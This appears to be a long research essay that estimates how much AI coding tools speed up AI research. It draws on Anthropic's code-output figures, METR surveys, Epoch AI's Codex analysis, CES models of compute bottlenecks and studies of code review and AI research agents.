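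Greenblatt's formula also comes close to Anthropic's statements if Anthropic's figures are parallel speedups. Taking the square root, as the AI Futures Model roughly does, converts parallel speedups of 4 and 40 into serial speedups of 2 and about 6.3. The formula then gives overall speedups of 1.3 and 2.2, almost exactly what Anthropic's statements imply. But this may be a coincidence, because poll respondents were asked about their own output, not about how many colleagues could replace the AI.

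Respondents may also have been thinking about speed instead of value. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI, many of which they would not have done by hand. The wording of the March poll should have prevented this, but only if respondents followed it closely. If the ratio between the logarithms of value and speed were the same at Anthropic, a fourfold increase in speed would correspond to a 1.5- to 2.4-fold increase in value. Greenblatt's guess is at the bottom of that range.

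### Working back from eight times as much code

In his July 2026 note, Kwa avoids relying on what people say about their productivity. He starts from the eightfold rise in merged code and asks how much faster researchers must be working to produce it. In the simplest version he uses a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (code)^p × (other work)^(1 − p)

Here p is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which he sets at 0.5. He assumes that AI does not speed up their other work. In a Cobb-Douglas function, people keep dividing their time as before, so the amount of other work stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times the research output. This is a serial labour speedup, directly comparable with Greenblatt's 1.55.

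The overall speedup depends heavily on the share of their time researchers used to spend coding. It would be 2 if they spent a third of their time on it, 2.3 at 40% and 3.5 at 60%. At 50%, it would be 2.83, or 3.22 if AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast. To reach the fourfold figure in Anthropic's poll, the other work would have to go twice as fast, because (8 × 2)^0.5 is 4. That would require a lot of help with reading, planning and interpreting results, where Anthropic's staff still found Claude weak.

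The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes how easily code can replace other work, which nobody has measured. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with the CES function, using its parameter sigma, where a low value means that extra code is worth little without more of everything else. The rise in code output (M), the speedup per hour of coding (s) and the labour speedup (U) are linked by

M = s^sigma / U^(sigma − 1)

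For each value of sigma, he finds the coding speedup that would lead researchers to produce eight times as much code:

| Sigma | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The labour speedup barely changes between rows, even though the assumptions about coding differ greatly. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little use for extra code, so they would produce eight times as much only if it took far less time to write. Coding then takes up little of their time, and they gain mainly by spending the freed hours on other work. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their hours coding, so they can reach eight times the output with a much smaller speedup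 per hour. They gain less from each hour of coding but spend many more hours on it.

This stability is partly luck. Near sigma = 1, the effect of changing sigma is approximately

change in ln U = p × (1 − p) × (−ln M + (ln M)²/2) × (sigma − 1)

The middle bracket is zero when M is about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. This is also why Kwa prefers to work from code output rather than the coding speedup. An eightfold rise in output gives nearly the same labour speedup at sigma = 0.5 and sigma = 2, whereas a coding speedup of 8 would give 2.2 at the first and 4.5 at the second.

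He thinks sigma is probably at least 0.5, because lower values would mean coding goes more than 23 times as fast and takes less than 17% of researchers' time. Data on how Anthropic's researchers now divide their hours would narrow the range further.

All of these versions assume that AI speeds up all code equally. Kwa also tries splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, where the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between the two, low-stakes code would have to go 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times. The labour speedup falls to 2.49 because much of the additional code is low-stakes. It rises from 2.33 to 2.66 as the low-stakes share of coding time falls from 90% to 30%.

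### Whether the extra code is worth as much

The calculation still requires AI-written lines to be worth about as much as the lines people wrote before. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers with access to AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task (range 1.22 to 2.57). That comparison included only ten developers, who used much older models. If AI inflated line counts at Anthropic by the same factor, the rise in code would be 4.4-fold after correcting for it, and Kwa's split between low-stakes and high-stakes code would give a labour speedup of 1.84 to 2.08.

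Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and in his experience the newer models are not much wordier. But he notes that nothing stops the code from getting longer if people become too busy to read it.

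The increase in quantity seems to come from AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. They compared 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who did not, and the adopters' code output rose sharply, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Across the company, commits (separate batches of changes to the code) per engineer rose about 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. Lines of code rose less over roughly the same months, so the average commit probably got shorter. This is weak evidence against padding, because agents may save their work more often. The study does not settle whether the code is useful, and it cautions that more code is not necessarily better, as NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing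 At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes.

Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In an earlier survey of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, such jobs made up 27% of the work they did with Claude's help. Kwa argues that this code must still have some value. If someone sensibly chooses to spend an hour making a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the tool must be worth at least an hour of ordinary work, so each hour of hand-coding it replaces is worth at least 4% of an ordinary hour. This minimum is very low, and it doesn't hold if people write code because working with AI is fun.

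Despite these doubts, Kwa keeps his central estimate of about 2.5. His METR colleague Nate Rush finds a speedup above 2 plausible for a single researcher, but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush suggests AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and around half of it might have very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. He is also less sure than Kwa about who counts as a contributor in Anthropic's average.

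Putting Rush's 2.5 into the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a labour speedup of 1.58, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55. The result depends more on sigma than it does with an input of 8, and ranges from about 1.45 to 1.7 as sigma falls from 2 to 0.5. Greenblatt's and Kwa's estimates could therefore reflect the same view of how coding contributes to research, and differ solely because a line of code is worth about a third of what it used to be.

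With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and algorithms at two thirds of AI progress, the competing estimates of labour convert as follows:

| Estimate | Labour speedup | Progress multiplier | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Code output really up 2.5 times | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Code output up 8 times at full value | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
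| Anthropic's poll taken literally | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |

The progress multiplier would reach 2 at a labour speedup of about 3.5, and Kwa thinks this could happen within a year of his note. Greenblatt's threshold of 5.3 is higher because he requires overall AI progress to double, including the part from larger training runs. Kwa finds even 1.77 alarming. He estimates that experiment compute is tripling every year. With an exponent of 0.45, that multiplies research speed by 1.6 annually, on top of whatever AI contributes.

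### The effort behind OpenAI's Codex

Estimating how long the code would have taken a person to write is one way to avoid counting lines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, did this for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Its analysis covers 41 core contributors from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models read each pull request, a proposed set of changes that the team then merged, and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it alone and without AI. Epoch took the median estimate and divided it evenly among the days on which the contributor had worked on those changes. Adding up each person's hours for each day gives:

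| Quarter | Days with contributions | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

On 8% of days in the latest quarter, a contributor merged more work than one person could do by hand in 24 hours without stopping. The figure was 2% a year earlier, but that represents about two days of work, so the comparison with late 2025 is more reliable. That comparison shows a sharp rise in 2026, at about the same time as the jump in Anthropic's code output.

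Epoch AI treats these hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or found a simpler design instead of spending 24 hours making the same change.

The hour estimates are also rough. The three models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order, but the highest estimate for the median pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also could not check when people had worked. If an engineer thinks about a design for three days and commits the code on the fourth, the method assigns all the work to the fourth day.

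On 75% of days in the latest quarter, the estimate was below 12 hours of work, so even taken at face value, the figures do not show engineers routinely doing several days' work in one. Research labour would probably speed up by less, because the contributors were building a software product, where tests can quickly show whether a change works.

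## Whether more labour can make up for limited experiment compute

Greenblatt's formula sets no upper limit on how much faster labour can speed up software progress. In the formula, a fortyfold labour speedup makes software progress 7.6 times as fast, without any extra experiment compute. Some researchers doubt that people could get that much more out of the same chips. If they are right, further gains in coding speed would stop helping at some point, perhaps quite soon.

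Most of this debate is about whether fully automated AI research would cause a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. Limited experiment compute also constrains the speedup from faster coding, which offers fewer ways around that limit than full automation does.

### How low the ceiling could be

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how much depends on rho. He gives labour and compute equal weight in a CES function and keeps compute at its present level:

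speed of progress = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^rho)^(1/rho)

L is labour as a multiple of its present amount. If rho is negative, the term containing L shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so speed approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/rho).

| Labour | rho = −1 | rho = −0.4 | rho = −0.2 | rho = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
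| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The ceiling is 102 at a rho of −0.15 and 1,024 at −0.1, so small differences in rho near zero change the ceiling greatly. But they matter only when labour grows a lot. At the labour speedups of 1.5 to 4 that people have claimed for 2026, every column except the first gives nearly the same result.

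At those lower speedups, the weight on compute matters more than rho. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-times labour speedup gives a progress multiplier of 1.58 with equal weights and a rho of 0. Lowering rho to −0.4 reduces the multiplier only to 1.52, but keeping rho at 0 and raising compute's weight to two thirds reduces it to 1.36. Raising the weight to two thirds also lowers the ceiling, from 32 to 7.6 at a rho of −0.2.

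Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put a weight of about two thirds on compute. Spending suggests a similar weight. In a Cobb-Douglas function, a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. With a labour exponent of one third, a fourfold labour speedup would give a multiplier of 1.6, compared with 2.1 using Greenblatt's 0.55. But as Greenblatt and Lifland point out, companies effectively can't pay more to get faster employees, so their wage bill may understate what extra speed would be worth.

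The values of rho in this debate mostly come from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a rho of about −0.4, and argued that a software intelligence explosion would therefore end early. Davidson gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economic estimates in general, none of which measures AI research.

### An estimate from AI companies' spending

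In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the parameter from AI companies' choices. They collected yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with the earliest from 2014 and the latest from 2024.

Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by using far more compute per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated

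log(research compute per employee) = constant + sigma × log(wage / price of compute)

with a separate constant for each company. Sigma is the elasticity of substitution that Kwa also uses, equal to 1/(1 − rho). Above 1, the speed of research has no ceiling, and below 1 it has one.

They then tried a version in which research needs a certain number of *near-frontier experiments*, whose size grows with the company's largest models. If models become ten times as big, the company needs ten times the research compute to run the same number of these experiments. This version adds training compute to the regression, and the estimate of sigma collapses:

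| Data | Sigma, compute counted directly | Sigma, compute counted in near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative sigma is impossible in the model, but −0.10 differs from zero by much less than the margin of error. The two main results have very different implications. With equal weights, a sigma of 2.58 means that four times the labour makes research 2.3 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it 35 times as fast. At a sigma of zero, extra labour does not speed up research without extra experiments.

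In a simplified example, the same history can support both estimates. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much research compute per employee. Its use of compute per employee has risen far more than the price fell, which gives a sigma of 2. But suppose its largest models also became a hundred times bigger. Each near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much relative to an employee's pay, yet the company still runs just as many per employee. It has not replaced expensive experiments with people, so sigma is zero.

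The dispute about rho is therefore partly about which input is scarce. Cheaper chips and better software keep increasing the number of experiments researchers can run if they can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to grow with the models.

Weak data make it hard to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company and year. Once the regression also holds training compute constant, headcount is the only part of "research compute per employee" that can still vary. The near-zero result therefore means only that, for a given amount of training compute, companies did not employ noticeably fewer people when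 people cost more relative to chips. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

The ratio of experiment compute to final training compute is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. That is nine to one instead of one to three, although the two estimates may define research compute differently. An error of the same size in every year would not change sigma, but nobody knows whether the ratio was stable.

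The version that counts compute directly has better data, but Whitfill and Wu note that if it described research correctly, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate of sigma. Its estimate is also less robust than they suggest. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but using different compute prices lowers sigma to 0.89. With equal weights, that implies a ceiling of roughly 300 instead of no ceiling. The 0.89 estimate is also close enough to 1 to be consistent with Cobb-Douglas.

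Other problems are that the headcounts include sales and operations staff, and that for many years the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites instead of company accounts. The data also describe companies hiring more people of the usual kind. Companies couldn't hire people who worked ten times as fast, so the estimates are a poor guide to a serial speedup.

### What five researchers expected

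Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, and that each copy was as skilled as that person and 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on separate chips.

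Forethought summarises their answers as a pace of progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The individual estimates vary just as much, and the interviewers also asked about particular savings:

| Researcher | A past project of their own | Overall pace of progress | No bugs | Smaller experiments | Better allocation of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | More than fixing bugs | About the same as fixing bugs |
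| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 | 2 to 5 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | "Massively" faster | Hardly any |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

In the equal-weights formula, multiplying labour by 900 gives a 2-fold speedup if rho is −1 and a 20-fold speedup if rho is about −0.07, so the interviews rule out very little. The interviewers also spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own contacts and considered most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

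Researcher 3's answers suggest that multiplying separate savings together, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did for AI 2027, can overstate the total speedup. The researcher's low estimates for fixing bugs, running smaller experiments and allocating resources better multiply to 200, but the researcher expected an overall speedup of only 20.

Most of the five thought that the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more labour would not help enormously. They disagreed about how wasteful current practice is. One thought companies already use their chips efficiently, especially in large experiments, and that competent researchers choose experiments nearly as well as the noise in their results allows. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could help a great deal.

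They said that small experiments use so little compute that the main limit is usually the time needed to write them, and that researchers find most bugs in these experiments before starting a large run. Faster coding would therefore let a company run many more small experiments but would help much less with large ones. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a little extra training, also needs few chips, and one researcher said a shortage of skilled people limits it more than compute does.

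### More research from the same chips

Davidson thinks the ceiling in AI research is probably high, with rho between −0.2 and 0. He doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could raise labour a millionfold. They also describe what happens soon after the ratio changes. Over longer periods, economists find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of.

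Davidson also argues that any ceiling below 10 is implausible in itself. A ceiling of 6, for example, would mean that even an unlimited number of vastly superhuman researchers could not make progress more than six times as fast with present chips. He reached this view after talking to AI researchers about what such a workforce could do, such as shrinking experiments, stopping them early and making every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so estimates from manufacturing probably understate the gains. But he derives rho from a guess about the ceiling, and someone who expects these methods to speed up progress at most fivefold would get a rho of −0.43 from the same formula.

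Davidson's strongest point is that researchers need experiments rather than chips as such. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. Labour also does not have to overcome every limit, because a single productive route may be enough. If work on architectures needs large experiments, researchers can turn to training data or to the software that lets models use tools.

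If AI speeds up only coding, the ceiling could be well below Davidson's. Engineers can still shrink, debug and stop experiments, and make software run faster. But his high ceiling also depends on better ideas, better experimental design and people who think faster. A reorganisation that might take automated researchers days would also take human managers much longer.

### The slow company

In a comment on Davidson's post, Greenblatt objected that the equal-weights calculation treats the present mix of labour and compute as balanced. He imagined a world with all of today's AI chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. Applied to that world, the same formula, with a rho of −0.4 and equal weights, implies that no number of superintelligent researchers could make progress more than 5.7 times as fast as Bob does. But real AI companies already make progress far more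 than 5.7 times as fast as Bob would.

Davidson replied that people in Bob's world would know the weights were wrong. Bob couldn't use the chips he had, so nobody there would pay for more. In the real world, companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers ask for more compute, which suggests that neither input is close to useless at the margin. This is a good reason to reject extreme weights, but it doesn't settle where the weights fall between, say, one third and two thirds.

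Greenblatt also objected on historical grounds. He estimated that compute for AI experiments grew about a hundred-millionfold in 13 years, while labour grew perhaps a hundredfold after allowing for how hard it is to divide research among more people. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become nearly worthless. This persuaded Davidson that rho is above −0.2 if compute means raw computing power. He thought the argument was much weaker if compute means the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown far less.

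The thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland about a company with slower and fewer researchers makes a similar case without a formula. All three of their imaginary companies have the same total compute:

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All as good as the best |

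Greenblatt guesses that the normal company could match the slow company's progress in a tenth of the time or less. By symmetry, he expects the automated company to be at least 10 times as productive as the normal one, and his best guess is 20 times.

His guesses closely match the labour exponent he uses elsewhere. He discounts extra people heavily, so the change in staff counts for a factor of about 3 at each step. Multiplying this by a fiftyfold change in working time changes effective labour by a factor of around 155 to 160, before counting quality. A tenfold change in progress then implies an exponent of 0.46, and a twentyfold change implies 0.59. Someone who finds his guesses natural should accept an exponent near 0.55, but the guesses add little independent support for that exponent because both express the same person's intuition.

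Someone who firmly believes that compute limits research can also accept that losing labour would slow it greatly, without accepting that adding labour would speed it up as much. With equal weights on labour and compute and a rho of −0.4, cutting labour by a factor of 155 makes research 37 times slower, while raising it by the same factor makes research only 4 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that such an asymmetry is possible, and compare it to growing wheat, where losing nearly all of the water ruins a harvest but a hundred times more water barely improves it.

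They reply that there is no obvious reason why extra labour would stop helping at the level of today's researchers. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly could also conclude that extra labour would not help their own companies, and they would be wrong. Davidson answers that the slow aliens would have more compute than they could use, whereas human researchers keep asking for more. He does not consider this decisive, because even the aliens could use spare chips to test designs automatically by brute force.

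Engineers' requests for more chips show that more compute would help, but they don't rule out that faster engineers would help too. The thought experiment makes it harder to believe that better labour could speed up research only slightly, at least if the labour improves in every respect. It is weaker evidence about faster coding alone, because the automated company also has far better judgement than the normal one.

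### Ideas that work only at scale

The main reason to expect a strong compute limit is that a small experiment may not show whether an idea will work in a large model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They treat whether experiments need to grow this way as the unresolved question.

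Researchers have found ideas that help at one model size but not at another. One of Forethought's interviewees mentioned training on human ratings of a model's answers, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate.

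Anson Ho of Epoch AI draws on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared modern transformers, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. To reach the same accuracy as the LSTM, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations, roughly the frontier of training compute in 2024 and 2025 by the paper's estimate, gives a saving of more than 20,000 times. Most of that saving comes from the switch to transformers and a later change in the balance between model size and training data.

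The gain from each of these ideas grew with the size of training runs. Measured software progress would therefore have been rapid from year to year even if researchers had discovered nothing new, because companies trained bigger models. This weakens one of Davidson's arguments. He says that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, so researchers have been able to run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. If much of the measured progress came from using older ideas in bigger runs, it could have continued even while a shortage of experiments slowed the discovery of new ideas.

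A commenter on Davidson's post also questioned whether experiments had become scarcer for individual companies. A company that raises its spending on training a hundredfold can raise its spending on experiments just as much and keep running hundreds of tests at a thousandth of frontier scale. Davidson thought companies had increased their training runs faster than that, but he was not confident.

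The transformer already had a sixfold advantage at 10^15 operations, about one second of work for an H100, a widely used AI chip, so the results do not show that finding the idea required a large experiment. Two or three tiny runs of increasing size would have suggested that the advantage was growing. However, this is easier to see in hindsight than it would have been to pick the transformer out of the many ideas that look promising in tiny runs and then fail.

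The figure of 20,000 also assumes that the pattern continues over at least another five orders of magnitude, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for the LSTM. The experiments did not test improvements in training data, which Ho thinks account for much of software progress. He points out that AI capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by ideas that need bigger runs.

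Faster coding probably helps more with data than with architectures. Engineers can build data pipelines and training environments without a near-frontier experiment for each one, although a company still needs some large runs to confirm that the data helps. Ho leans towards the view that compute strongly limits progress overall, but he puts about a 15% chance on five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year after AI automates research.

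### Experiments that have to wait for each other

More chips would not remove every delay either. Four five-day experiments take at least 20 days if each depends on the previous result, even with instant coding.

Davidson concedes that Greenblatt's historical argument does not rule out a limit on how many rounds of experiments fit into a month, because such a limit is consistent with enormous growth in compute. He still doubts that the limit is severe, because engineers can make experiments faster and more informative, and because no other science seems to have reached a point where extra research effort was useless. To stop progress from going ten times as fast, the limit would also have to become severe at about the present pace.

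Trammell thinks standard models leave out a related limit. In these models, enough research effort can make progress arbitrarily fast. He proposes that useful effort is capped at the amount people can divide up, coordinate and recombine with current tools. For example, sending every engineer in the world to a robot factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because the improvements would still need several rounds of testing.

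Better tools raise Trammell's limit. A simulator would let engineers test many changes to the factory at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents does something similar for research. What happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the usual forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without end, but later. If they support only steady growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate further.

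Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so there is little historical evidence about how high this limit is. AI agents might raise it sharply, because new copies start with everything the existing ones know and can read each other's code and experiment logs without months of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

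Trammell's limit applies mainly to coding gains from running more agents at once. Agents that finish each task sooner shorten the gaps between experiments in a chain, until running the experiments takes almost all the remaining time.

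## What happens when code is written faster but judgement and review are not

Even with faster coding, people still have to wait for experiments. They also have to decide what to build, check that the code does what they wanted, and work out what the results mean. Ordinary software development is a good place to see how much these human steps limit output, because its developers have had AI coding tools for years and mostly don't need scarce chips to test their work.

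### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied the public work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting website. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that take on a task and return with finished changes. Developers who had adopted all three made 2.8 times as many commits as they would have without AI, but only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions of a program that users install. If releases rise as a fixed power of commits, that power is

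ln 1.3 / ln 2.8 = 0.25

The exponent depends heavily on which measure of coding we start from:

| Measure | Increase with all three kinds of tool | Exponent from this measure to releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 0.09 |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 0.19 |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 0.25 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 0.29 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 0.65 |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 1 |

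Demirer and colleagues also happen to report a figure of 0.25, but theirs is the sigma of the CES function that combines the output of one stage, such as code, with human effort at the next, such as review. It corresponds to a rho of −3. If code and later human effort had equal weight, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26% unless AI helped with that stage too. An exponent of 0.25 would instead turn a hundredfold rise in commits into 3.2 times as many releases.

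The increases in commits and releases are not fully comparable. The method drops anyone who released nothing in the eleven weeks before adopting a tool, so the release estimates cover far fewer people. Among adopters of OpenAI's Codex, for example, the commit estimate covers 41,139 developers and the release estimate covers 3,033. AI raised commits most among less active developers, and people who release software regularly are probably more active than average, so their commits may have risen less. If their commits only doubled, the exponent would be 0.38.

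A release also has no fixed size. A team that publishes a new version every month could put twice as much into each one without changing the number of releases. Both problems suggest that 0.25 underestimates how much finished work the extra coding produced.

However, users do not seem to have gained much from the extra releases. Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose after mid-2025 in most of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data cannot show which.

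### Reviewing twice as many changes

The GitHub data show that gains shrink between writing code and releasing it, but they don't show what happens inside a company as the code accumulates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their rate of merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

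Not all of that increase is due to AI. In their main analysis, he and his colleagues estimate that AI made a given developer 1.46 times as productive by this measure, after removing changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Only about 12% came immediately after a developer adopted the tools, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically clear, and both methods may count some of AI's effect as other changes over time.

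Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold:

| Review of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number that received written comments from a person rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

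So the company avoided a review bottleneck largely by requiring less human review. It is hard to tell whether this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these short-term measures would not detect code that works today but is hard to maintain. When people did review AI-written changes, the time from first review to merge was about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same author.

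Light review of AI code is common elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. When reviewers do look, AI code may take more of their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review.

He and colleagues call their results an upper envelope, not an industry average, because almost everything at this company favoured AI. It was young, had many new projects and set no limit on spending for AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code from 2022 or later, but by only 12% in older code, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Pull request counts measure activity, not the value of what people built. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the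 target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but that does not show that the added code was useful.

### Research questions that no test can score

Research requires judgement before there is any code to review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this part of the work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. Their authors had submitted the two papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and agreed to grade the agents' answers as if reviewing them for the conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resembles the data it started with.

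The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each paper, $3,000 of AI use and separate credit for chips. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem people had to fix was a bug in the software running the agents. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators predicted the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

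The papers were still poor. The original authors scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents abandoned those ideas after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. On the personas question, the agent planned to spend about two days comparing three methods but settled on the first after five hours. On the other question, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that the internal signals it was looking for did not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

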